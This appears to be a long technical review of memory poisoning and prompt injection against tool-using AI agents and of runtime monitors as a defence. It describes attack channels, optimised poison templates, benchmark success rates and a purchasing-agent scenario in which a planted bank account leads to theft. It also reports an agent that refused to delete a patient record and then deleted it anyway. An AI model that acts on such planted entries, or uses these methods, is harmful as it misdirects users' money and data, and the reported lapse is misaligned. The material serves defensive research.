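# Poisoned memory and irreversible actions in AI agents: what runtime assurance can and cannot guarantee

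## Agents with memory and tools, and what a safety guarantee would have to say

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It reads text and generates more, and some of what it generates makes other software act, for example to search a website, edit a file or send a payment. Many agents also keep notes between sessions. Someone who plants a false note can cause a payment or a deletion weeks later, and some of these effects are permanent. Runtime assurance puts a trusted mechanism between a controller that nobody can fully verify and the things it controls. Engineers developed it for factories and aircraft, and researchers are now trying to adapt it to agents. The guarantees it can offer there depend on how an agent works.

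### The loop and the store

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle that the company's coding agent follows. The software puts the user's request into a prompt, which is the text sent to the model, and the model generates a response. The response may be a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something. If it is a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat many times before the model produces an ordinary message and control returns to the user. OpenAI points out that this final message is often the lesser part of the output. A coding agent's main output is the code it has changed on the user's machine, and a purchasing agent's is the payments it has made.

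Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs this process itself, and "workflow" for those in which programmers have set the steps in advance. The difference matters for safety because engineers of older safety-critical software write the order of steps as explicit logic and can verify it, whereas an agent's next step comes from text generation (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026, *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*). Yu, Carroll and Bentley asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run the agent refused, calling the request unethical and illegal, but then read the database file several times and wrote code to remove the record. Newer models have superseded the ones they tested, which included GPT-4o, so the frequency of such lapses may have changed. But nothing in the basic loop ensures that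 a model's next tool call is consistent with what it has said.

According to *Context engineering*, a guide for developers (He, 2026), tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages accumulate as the loop runs, until they reach the limit of what the model can take in. One remedy is persistent memory, which is text or records that the agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents of this memory into facts, records of how past tasks went, and procedures the agent can load and follow. It rates procedures as the most damaging target because they directly govern what the agent does, while facts only inform it.

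Memory works in three stages, which Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls write, retrieve and act. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put them into two formulas. Let *M* be the store and *U* what the agent receives in one session, that is, the user's question with any document or web page that comes with it. A writing function *W* adds entries:

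*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

In a later session a new input *U′* arrives. A retrieval function *R* selects entries that look relevant, and the model *G* generates its output *y* from both:

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

If *y* contains a tool call, the agent acts. The old input *U* does not appear in the second formula, so the old web page can still influence the agent only through the entries *W* made from it. Those entries include the page's address and context only if someone designed *W* to keep them. *W* may be the model itself, calling a memory tool, or a separate program that selects what to keep after the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues note that when *W* is a separate program, the agent has already taken in the hostile text by the time the program runs.

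### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

In prompt injection, the older of the two attacks, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attack works only while the hostile text is in the prompt, so it ends with the session, and the attacker has to get the text in front of the agent again to have any further effect. Memory poisoning removes that limit by storing false or hostile content in the agent's persistent memory, where it steers later behaviour. Dash and colleagues stress that a single successful write is enough to do this.

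*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, gives a compact notation for this. An agent works through a series of sessions, and *M*ₜ is the state of its memory after session *t*. In a single session, the attacker appends a string *p* to one tool result *o*, so the agent reads *o* followed by *p*. The attacker does not change the user's requests, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or any later tool results. Every later session therefore runs on clean inputs, except for what the agent retrieves from memory.

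*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, describes the usual design as episodic, meaning that the agent gets a task, finishes it and resets. A common way to judge an agent's safety is to check that its prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised. This is a fair test for an episodic agent, but when stored records can shape or authorise the next action, it leaves out those records.

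The delay gives the attack more ways to fail. Pulipaka and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent writes the false entry, retrieves it in a later session and then behaves as the attacker intended. Their measure of success multiplies three indicators, each either 0 or 1, so a failure at any stage makes the result 0. This helps the defender somewhat, because blocking any one of the three stages is enough to stop the attack.

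### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company has a purchasing agent that looks up suppliers, keeps notes on them and pays their invoices. An employee asks it to compare delivery terms. The agent opens a web page about one of the company's regular suppliers, where somebody has planted a false claim that the supplier has changed banks, along with the number of a thief's account. The agent records the change and the account number in a note, in its own words, and the session ends. Three weeks later, another employee gives it a genuine invoice from that supplier and asks it to pay. The agent searches its memory for the supplier's name, retrieves the note and calls the payment tool with the thief's account number.

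Louck describes a similar case, in which a web page tells the agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. As in the purchasing case, the agent summarizes the page in its own note and acts on the note weeks later. Louck uses "laundering" for a change that hides an entry's untrusted origin but keeps its effect, as the agent's summary does here. The origin is the channel through which the entry reached memory, which may be the user, an authenticated tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. In the purchasing case, the planted line can be a plain statement about a bank account rather than an instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss it.

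When the agent pays, the invoice is real, the employee is authorized to request payment, the agent is authorized to make it, and the tool call is correctly formed. Only the account number is wrong, and nothing in the number shows where it came from. There was also little to notice three weeks earlier, when a note changed but no money moved.

The purchasing agent combines an old, inconspicuous cause with an immediate effect. Once the thief has emptied the account, the payment may be an irreversible action, meaning one whose effect no available operation can undo at acceptable cost. If poisoned notes could only affect work that the company can redo, it could tolerate discovering them late. If the payment followed within the same session as the web page, anyone reading the transcript would find cause and effect a few lines apart. Deleting the note after an irreversible payment protects only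 future invoices. Money from an insurer would be compensation, a later action that offsets the loss without restoring the earlier state. Finding the note at all requires a record that leads from the payment back to it. Ding and colleagues argue for this kind of record, holding that outside commitments must stay traceable to the stored state that authorised them.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a trusted mechanism that watches a separate, untrusted controller during operation and blocks, corrects or replaces its unsafe actions. Its runtime monitor observes actions and decides whether each may proceed. The idea comes from control engineering. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented the Simplex architecture, which lets a factory install new control software while the plant is running and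 tolerates errors in the new part. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an F-16 over Arizona whose student pilot, the controller in this case, passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system predicted that it would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

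Hobbs and colleagues emphasise that such a mechanism does not depend on how the primary controller works. Engineers do not have to verify the controller to the same standard, and they can replace it without verifying the safety mechanism again. This is a large attraction for a company that changes language models every few months. The same monitor could also stop errors that no attacker caused, such as the model swapping two digits in an account number.

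The analogy is weaker in one respect. The aircraft's system can predict a collision from position, speed and a terrain map, but no field of the tool call shows whether an account belongs to the supplier. To check the payment, the monitor needs either a reliable record of where the account number came from or an independent source to compare it with, and the company has to set this up before the invoice arrives. The monitor does have an easy fallback that a diving aircraft lacks, because it can usually hold the payment and wait.

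### Three kinds of claim

"Guarantee" has more than one meaning in this literature. Here it means a claim that, under stated assumptions, a stated failure cannot occur or occurs with at most a stated probability. This includes proofs and probability bounds but not test results, which often appear in the same paper.

A proof covers every case within a mathematical model, as long as its assumptions hold. Louck writes the three memory stages as a formal model and uses a program called a model checker to check every state the model can reach. The checker tests that no item from an untrusted outside source causes a consequential action (one that changes something outside the agent) unless independent trusted sources support it or the user authorises that specific action. The model has only three memory slots and at most two sessions, but a further argument, partly done by hand, extends the result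 towards larger models. Louck states that all of this assumes the monitor labels each entry with its true origin, which it takes from the channel and never from the content. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, the false entry carries a trusted label even though the proof remains correct.

Proofs can also establish less than a quick reading suggests. *PerMIT* (2026) proves that an attacker cannot alter what the protected agent does without causing a difference in the complete record of what the user's display presents. This constrains the attacker, but the theorem does not show whether the user will notice the difference.

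A probability bound is a numerical claim that a failure is rare. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses "guarantee" only in this sense: if the environment meets a stated assumption, the property holds with at least a stated probability. The paper cites a notation, (*p*, *δ*, *k*), in which a rule holds with probability at least *p*, at confidence 1 − *δ*, over windows of *k* steps. With *p* = 0.99, *δ* = 0.05 and *k* = 50, an engineer would claim 95 per cent confidence that the rule holds over a 50-step window with probability at least 99 per cent. *SMSR* (2026) proposes a two-parameter definition specifically for agent memory under attack. The main weakness of such bounds is usually the data used to estimate them. Bensalem and colleagues say it is still unsolved how to estimate a bound from runs that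 are not independent, and how to keep it valid when conditions drift after deployment. An attacker makes both problems worse by choosing inputs that work instead of drawing them at random.

The usual measure in testing is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that produce the attacker's intended result. One successful attack refutes a claim of safety, but failed attacks are evidence only about the attacks tried and the models and settings tested. Bensalem and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for safety-critical use, because nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance. I doubt many engineers would dispute that, though testing is still the only way to find out whether the running software behaves like the model in the proof.

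### What a guarantee has to name

A safety guarantee can be checked only if it specifies the failure it rules out, what the attacker can do, which components are assumed to be trustworthy, and the period or number of actions it covers.

A safety guarantee for an agent has to name the failures it rules out, which "the agent is secure" does not do. Sha and colleagues define safety specifications as conditions that rule out mishap states, the states in which damage or injury occurs. Here, the company wants to prevent a payment to the wrong account. A monitor cannot evaluate whether an account is wrong, but it can check whether the account differs from the one in the company's supplier register. If the register is out of date, that check can block a correct payment or allow a wrong one. The guarantee also does not cover failures it leaves unnamed. Louck covers consequential actions and leaves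 answers largely uncovered, so the agent might still quote the thief's account number in a reply, and an employee might then make the transfer by hand.

The attackers assumed in these papers differ a good deal in strength, so a reader who compares two defences without comparing their attackers will misjudge both. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who can plant text in web pages, emails and documents but cannot read or edit the memory store, change the system prompt or pose as the user. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) assumes an attacker who can write to the agent's memory. A defence that holds against the second attacker offers more protection, for example against a dishonest employee with access to the database.

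Every safety guarantee depends on trusting some component. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* treats the memory store as untrusted and relies on a separate log of the safety steps the system actually carried out, and on the code that performs actions. An attacker can still write a note claiming that a check took place, but cannot make that check appear in the log. For the purchasing agent, the obvious component to trust is the supplier register, provided the agent has no permission to edit it. Otherwise the agent could copy the false account number from the web page into its note and from the note into the register, and the monitor would find that the thief's account matches the register.

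A guarantee also has to state the period it covers. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, defines reliability as the probability of no failure over a mission of stated length, commonly *R*(*t*) = *e*^(−*λt*) for a failure rate *λ*. If an agent makes one bad payment in 10,000 on average, it has about a 99 per cent chance of making 100 payments without a bad one, and about a 37 per cent chance of making 10,000. Aviation rules avoid ambiguity about the period by fixing the unit. The threshold for "extremely improbable" that Hobbs and colleagues quote is one in a billion flight hours. A proof does not become less likely to hold with use, but its assumptions can stop being true, as when someone adds a new tool or leaks a key, so it also needs a date.

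For the purchasing agent, an assessor would want a claim of roughly this form:

> The purchasing agent will send money only to the account that the company's supplier register lists for the supplier on the invoice, or to an account that an authorised employee has approved for that invoice and that amount. This guarantee covers twelve months from the agent's first day of use or its first 10,000 payments, whichever ends first. It holds even if an attacker controls every web page, document and email the agent reads and uses them to plant false entries in its memory. It assumes that every payment passes through the runtime monitor, and that neither the attacker nor the agent can alter the monitor, the register, the payment tool or the channel through which employees give their approval.

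## Tracing how false entries enter memory and lead to actions

The guarantee for the purchasing agent has to hold even if an attacker writes every web page and email the agent reads. Anyone designing or checking the protection first has to know which of those texts can reach memory and what happens to them afterwards. Dash and colleagues examined how current agents write to long-term memory and sorted the routes by what triggers a write and what determines the entry's content.

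### The four write channels

The simplest way for a false entry to enter memory is through an explicit instruction. If the prompt contains an instruction to store something, the agent stores it as given. Designers intend this feature for users, but a similar instruction in a document can also trigger it.

A second channel is a standing rule in the system prompt, typically to save whatever seems relevant or important. Without anyone requesting a write, the model decides which incoming text fits the rule and words the entry itself. The false bank details in the purchasing example entered memory this way.

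Agents also write to memory during compaction. When the prompt is nearly full or the session is ending, the software has the model summarize the conversation and then saves the summary. Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a stored procedure, called a skill. Events during the task trigger this, such as a new workflow or a recovery from an error.

An explicit instruction leaves the source's wording intact. In the other three channels, the model chooses or rewrites the content, which launders it without any effort by the attacker.

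To map an agent's exposure, an assessor can list every outside source the agent reads and check, for each channel, whether text from that source can be in the prompt when the agent writes to memory through that channel. For the purchasing agent, the sources would include supplier websites, emails and invoices. If the agent cannot create skills, the assessor can skip that channel. Compaction usually still applies, because it takes in whatever is in the prompt, including pages the agent opened for unrelated reasons. An attacker needs little inside knowledge to use these channels, because public documentation is often enough to learn what sort of content an agent keeps or roughly how much text fills its prompt.

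### Nine weaknesses behind the channels

Dash and colleagues trace the exposure to nine weaknesses, two of which are limitations of language models. A model receives commands and data as one sequence of text, with no structural difference between them, and it cannot reliably identify the source of each statement when several sources share the prompt.

Another two are in the developers' instructions. The rule about what to remember is usually vague, so a false statement that looks relevant satisfies it. Developers also rarely tell the model to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart during compaction.

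The remaining five are in the surrounding software. Nothing checks an entry after the model decides to write it and before it is stored. Text from all sources goes into one prompt. An outsider can influence when compaction happens by supplying a document of the right length to fill the prompt while the hostile passage is still in it. Agents save new skills without inspection. Agents that refine their own skills also treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed, so a hostile step that causes no error becomes more firmly established with each use, and later steps may depend on it.

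A company that buys its model from someone else can do little about the first two weaknesses, but it can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon and address the five software weaknesses with ordinary engineering work. Dash and colleagues derived the list by analysing how agents work. They did not remove the weaknesses one at a time to measure how much each contributes, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking.

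### Six attack classes, tested on two agents

The paper describes six classes of attack, grouped by the channel and the weaknesses they exploit. Explicit command insertion uses outside material that contains a hidden instruction to remember something. Conditional command insertion makes the instruction depend on an ordinary reply from the user, such as saying yes to a harmless question, so that the memory write seems to follow from what the user said. Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats a claim in several wordings, which a summariser tends to treat as a sign of importance.

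The other three contain no command. In policy-conformant fact injection, the attacker words a falsehood like the facts the agent has been told to keep. In false precedent insertion, the attacker supplies an invented record of a past success that includes a hostile step. In skill-procedure insertion, the attacker gets a hostile step into a task that the agent will turn into a skill.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to test all six. It has 3,240 cases, 240 for skills and 600 for each of the other classes, across seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing and file handling. They ran it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and on HERMES, an agent from Nous Research. Each case takes two sessions. In the first session, the agent does a task that involves the poisoned material, and another language model then checks the agent's memory for the target instruction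 or a paraphrase. In the second session, a user asks something related, and the judging model decides whether the agent's response reflects the poison.

The paper calls the first figure the attack success rate, although it measures only how often the poison was written to memory. The second figure covers only the cases in which that write succeeded. The "both" columns below show the product of the two, which is the share of all cases in which the poison was both stored and acted on.

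| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | acted on, if written | both | HERMES: written | acted on, if written | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Fact injection | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
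| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Skill procedure | no such channel | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

The poison in the purchasing example is a fact injection, an attack that worked from start to finish in about one case in 200 on OpenClaw and more than one in four on HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from the software around it. HERMES has a looser rule about what to keep, starts compacting at 2,200 characters, and places its stored memory in the system prompt at the start of every session. Dash and colleagues describe OpenClaw as searching its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, but Pulipaka and colleagues list it among the systems that load every memory into the prompt. The two papers may cover different versions or settings, which is a reason to examine the configuration a company runs rather than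 rely on published figures for the product.

The main limit of these results is that they come from a single model, and Dash and colleagues acknowledge that others may behave differently. Their tests also simplify delivery. For email, Slack and web browsing, the testers put the poisoned text directly in the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. They labelled the text as external data and told the agent not to trust it. The figures for those tasks may be too low, because a deployed agent may get no such warning, or too high, because it may never open the poisoned page.

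### The sleeper-memory study

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six stronger models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured writing, retrieval and use separately.

For the writing stage, the researchers paired documents with false memories in 700 combinations. In 500 of them, the false memory concerned how the assistant should talk or advise, such as an invented brand preference. The other 200 were meant to trigger actions, such as sending files to an outside address. The attack used the same template for every document. The researchers developed it over several rounds in which one language model proposed wordings and another explained why they had failed.

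The optimised template got 99.8 per cent of the behaviour memories into GPT-5.5, compared with 4.2 per cent for an older attack that places the false memory in a fake customer review. Both attacks were tested with the same memory tool. A vendor that had tested only the older attack could have reported in good faith that the model was nearly immune.

The 99.8 per cent figure applies to behaviour memories when the model writes to memory itself. For memories aimed at actions, GPT-5.5 wrote 91.5 per cent. When a separate program did the writing, the rates fell to 75.0 per cent for behaviour memories and 46.5 per cent for those aimed at actions. In these tests the program saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the poison had to get into the reply first. The writing rate also varied with the program's model, from 11 to 53 per cent across five models in a smaller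 comparison with GPT-5.5 as the assistant.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. It wrote 64.2 per cent of the behaviour memories but only 6.5 per cent of those aimed at actions, and it often told the user that the document contained a hidden request. But a model's resistance depends partly on its setup, since GPT-5.5 wrote fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tool of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

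In the retrieval stage, when a second model chose which memories to give the agent, it selected the action memories for 94 to 98 per cent of later tasks related to the false memory and 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. A similarity search always returned the five nearest entries from a pool of 40 to 60, however poor the match, and the poisoned entry was among them at least 98 per cent of the time even when the task was unrelated.

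The last stage took place in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw. On related tasks, once the poisoned memory was in the prompt, agents carried out or attempted the attacker's intended action in 60 per cent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 89 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On unrelated tasks, they did so in 6 to 17 per cent of cases. The paper's introduction describes the related-task figures as retrieval rates, but its results table shows that they measure use after retrieval.

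Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call contextual assimilation. A poisoned memory works best when it resembles a preference or a workflow requirement, because the agent can then do what the user asked and what the attacker wanted with one action. The purchasing agent's payment to the thief is an example.

### Combining the stages

With GPT-5.5, 99.8 per cent of false memories about behaviour were written, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 89 per cent of false memories about actions led to the intended action. Because these figures come from different models and different kinds of memory, they cannot be combined to conclude that nearly nine in ten attacks succeed.

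The 60 to 89 per cent range was also measured with the memory already in place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote so few of the action memories that the researchers would have had almost nothing to test in the later stages. They therefore asked each model directly to save the hostile goals, and where a model refused, they used the wording that a more compliant model had saved. The 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 thus measures how it treats entries that it would seldom have written itself.

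To get the probability of the whole attack, each rate has to be conditional on the stages before it:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(used, given written and retrieved)

Pulipaka and colleagues also ran this version, in which the same cases pass through all three stages. With GPT-5.5, memories aimed at actions and a related later task, 100 attacks went as follows. The agent wrote 79 of the false memories, the retrieval model later selected 78 of those, and 65 of the 78 led to the intended action:

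0.790 × 0.987 × 0.833 = 0.650

The end-to-end rate is 65 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it is 3 per cent, because the agent wrote only three of the 100 memories, though all three were then retrieved and used. When the later task was unrelated, GPT-5.5 wrote 85 memories, the retrieval model selected 17 of them, and the agent used two, for a rate of 2 per cent.

Even the 65 per cent rate applies only if the agent reads the hostile document and a related task follows. The purchasing agent is almost certain to get a related task, since the supplier will send another invoice. No benchmark can measure how often the agent will open a poisoned page, because that depends on its daily work. If it happened once in 1,000 supplier searches, and the other rates held, about one search in 1,500 would lead to a successful attack.

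### Many later sessions

MPBench and the sleeper-memory study each examine one later session. *MemoryDojo* follows an agent through a series of up to 60 later sessions after a single poisoned tool result. Its 155 series use office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and it keeps the agent's model fixed while varying the memory system. The five memory systems differ widely in design. For example, A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti keeps a graph of entities and their relations, and Mem0 keeps a list of extracted facts.

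With GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, four of the five memory systems stored at least part of the poison in at least about 98 per cent of runs. Mem0 did so in 61 per cent, possibly because extracting facts discards some of the text. Retrieval varied much more between systems. Graphiti returned the poison in 33 per cent of later sessions and A-MEM in 90 per cent. In one Graphiti run that the researchers inspected, the store held the poison word for word, but the search returned only short statements of relations that omitted it. Across the five systems, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8 to 21 per cent of later tasks.

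The researchers then had a stronger model rewrite the poisoned text for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs. This raised the share of later tasks affected to 9–46 per cent, and the share of runs affected at least once from 15–46 per cent to 30–71 per cent. The rewritten text also had more effect later than at first. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed it in only 4 per cent of the sessions in which it read the text, but did so at least once afterwards in 30 per cent of runs. Testing only the first session would have missed most of these effects, so delayed effects need tests designed to detect them.

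When an agent acts on a poisoned note and then records what it did, it may also copy the note's instruction into the new record. With the rewritten poison, at least one such copy was retrieved in 37 to 63 per cent of the sessions where any poison was retrieved, depending on the memory system. Deleting the original note would leave these copies in place.

These runs began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker, so *MemoryDojo* repeated its mixed-task runs after filling the memory with around 50 earlier conversations. The systems stored the poison about as often as before, but it was now one of many entries that could be retrieved, and the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0 and 5.3 per cent. With Letta, the most exposed system in the original mixed-task runs, no later tasks were affected.

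A low rate per task can still mean a high rate per deployment. Memora had the 5.3 per cent rate per task, but in 45 per cent of its runs the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. For an irrecoverable payment, the rate per run is the relevant figure, because one successful attack is enough to cause the loss.

### How earlier attacks fare in a fuller memory

The effect of a filled memory also casts doubt on some of the best-known earlier results. AgentPoison, from 2024, showed that a poisoned entry can take over an agent's actions, but it assumed an attacker with direct access to the memory or knowledge base. MINJA, from 2025, assumed only an ordinary user who sends queries and shares the agent's memory with other users. Over several queries, this attacker leads the agent to a false association, signals that it is worth remembering, and shortens the attack text each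 time so that the final entry is brief and plausible. MINJA reported that more than 95 per cent of its injections succeeded and that over 70 per cent of attacks had the intended effect on most datasets.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on an agent that answers questions from hospital records and has a memory shared by all staff. The attack is meant to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asks about another. When the memory began empty, the attack succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory began with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

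The two models resisted the attack in different ways. With GPT-4o-mini, legitimate entries usually filled the three places for retrieved memories, so the poisoned entries seldom reached the prompt. With Llama, the injection still succeeded almost every time, but the model followed the correct examples beside the poisoned ones.

The protection weakened as the agent retrieved more entries. When the limit rose from three to ten, the attack succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent on Llama. Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital system, with millions of records, to be very hard to poison this way, but a test with six entries is weak evidence for that. The test also used two small, old models and one pair of patients. It had 50 variants of the attack text, but 50 attempts cannot produce a success rate of 6.67 per cent, so some of the figures probably come from fewer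 attempts.

What seems to protect an agent is the number of legitimate entries that match the same query, and the total size of the memory matters less. An attacker can work on the match as well. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, score a poisoned text *p* against a set *T* of requests that a user is likely to make:

Score(*p*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ cos(*E*(*p*), *E*(*q*)), summed over all *q* in *T*

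*E* turns a text into a vector, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A similarity search is more likely to return poison with a higher score. Pulipaka and colleagues rewrote their false memories on the same principle. The health-record agent used a cruder search, which counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. MINJA's poison was at a disadvantage in that search because it had to name a second patient whom the later question would not mention. A better-worded attack would not have this disadvantage.

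Torres and colleagues consider the attackers in AgentPoison and MINJA unrealistic, since AgentPoison requires access to the agent's memory and MINJA requires access to the agent itself. This objection is fair for a personal assistant with a single user but less convincing for a shared company agent, because every employee, and anyone who steals an employee's password, can do what MINJA requires. Their own attack, GhostWriter, needs only an email. The agent reads incoming mail without being asked and saves what it learns, such as a false claim that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later writes to that colleague, the agent sends the message to the attacker. On average across five agents and four models, about 98 per cent of the injections succeeded, and the rate at which they took effect was about 60 per cent.

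The purchasing case is the same, with a bank account in place of the email address. If the company has paid a supplier for years, the agent's memory will hold many notes that agree on the correct account, and these might crowd out the false one, as they did in the hospital test. It will hold hardly any for a supplier in its first month. Whoever maps the agent's exposure should look at new suppliers first, because a thief can choose which supplier to imitate.

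### Cases outside the laboratory

Some of these attacks work on widely used products. Pulipaka and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their automated tests and tried them by hand on public web interfaces. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 of 25 and Kimi K2.6 in 22 of 25. Because they chose attacks that had worked before, these counts don't measure how often an arbitrary attack would succeed on these products.

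Security researchers have published similar findings. Dash and colleagues cite Johann Rehberger's February 2025 work on the memory of Google's Gemini and an October 2025 report on Amazon Bedrock by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks.

There is also evidence that memory poisoning is used for profit. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a report on companies that plant self-serving recommendations in the memories of other people's assistants. The researchers call this AI recommendation poisoning. *MemoryDojo* cites the report together with a May 2026 warning from the security firm Socket about a cryptocurrency-stealing program that had spread through 34 software packages.

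Planted recommendations are an unsurprising starting point for such use. In the sleeper-memory study, commercial manipulation was among the easiest kinds of false memory to plant. Once planted, memories that promoted a product or brand influenced about 41 per cent of later conversations, averaged across the six models and across related and unrelated topics. A user who gets a slightly biased suggestion also has little reason to suspect the assistant's memory, whereas an unpaid supplier will eventually ask about the missing payment.

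## Screening stored text, signing it and sampling it

The simplest protection against a poisoned note is to inspect its text and reject it if it looks suspicious. *The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts memory defences by whether they operate when the agent writes to memory, retrieves from it or acts. Screening can run at any of these points, and a company can add it to an existing agent without changing the model. To protect the purchasing agent, screening would have to stop a note that gives a false bank account for a supplier.

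### Screening for suspicious content

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a memory product that screens every new entry in up to four stages. The software checks the entry's length and format, searches it for passwords and other secrets, compares it with known patterns of injected commands and, in riskier cases, uses a language model to classify it. The full pipeline caught 83 per cent of a standard set of prompt injections and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of harmless sentences containing words that attackers often use. The 1.5 per cent false-alarm rate in the abstract is for a version without the language model, and that version caught only 62 per cent of the injections.

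Karunanidhi then wrote 360 plain falsehoods into the memory, for example that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. The pipeline blocked none of them. They made up only 1.2 per cent of the stored text, but the agent's accuracy on 120 questions about past conversations fell from 85 to 30 per cent. A language model had written each falsehood in a single attempt, reusing words from the question whose answer it was meant to corrupt. A determined attacker would probably do more damage. Karunanidhi, whose own company makes the product, has little motive to exaggerate its failure.

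A better scanner would not solve the problem, because it would need the user's actual playlist count, and an agent with that count would not need the memory. Likewise, the purchasing agent's note, "The supplier now uses account 222", reads the same whether it is true or false.

Laundering makes content even less informative. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that when an agent summarizes a hostile page, the result is an authentic summary of what it read. Without a record of origin, a filter cannot distinguish that summary from a harmless summary of the same material.

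### Trust scores and the threshold problem

Some defences score each candidate entry and admit only those above a threshold. Sunil and colleagues built one for their health-record agent. It scores each entry from 0 to 1 by checking whether the generated code is safe and relevant to the question, whether the answer is correct, and whether any phrases redirect one patient's number to another. At retrieval, the score declines with the entry's age, and the agent ignores entries whose scores have fallen too low.

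The researchers tested this defence against 101 poisoned queries with two models. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate entries, the highest of which scored 0.4, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration, since a strict one rejects everything and a loose one admits subtle attacks. But their two runs used different models and the same threshold. In the Gemini run, every stored entry scored 1.0, whether poisoned or harmless, and every rejected entry scored 0.4 or less. Any threshold between those values would have given the same result, and no threshold could have separated the stored poisoned entries from the harmless ones. The scoring also compared answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a deployed agent would not have.

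Lowering an entry's trust score as it ages would hurt the purchasing agent. The supplier's genuine account details may be several years old and the thief's only three weeks old, so the genuine details would lose trust first.

Another use of trust is in ranking. In the product that Karunanidhi tested, an entry's rank depends mainly on

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

where similarity measures how well the entry matches the question. Trust is 0 for an untrusted outside source and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted entry therefore outranks a trusted one when its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. With the weights the company shipped, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin was 0.175. The falsehoods had an advantage of 0.32, so the trust term made almost no difference, and accuracy under attack was 31.7 per cent instead of 30.

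Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the margin to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5 per cent. Karunanidhi then ran a test without any poison in which the correct evidence came from untrusted sources. The new weights pushed all of it out of the search results, and accuracy fell from 85.8 to 4.2 per cent. A purchasing agent with these settings could fail to retrieve delivery terms it had found on a supplier's website. Karunanidhi argues that no intermediate weight would work either, but measured only these two settings. Karunanidhi instead proposes capping the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted sources, which nobody has yet tested on this system.

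### Comparing entries with one another

Comparing a false entry with other entries might expose it even if checking it alone does not. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that harm often appears only in context. It cites a benchmark in which detectors that examined entries one at a time missed 66 per cent of the poisoned ones.

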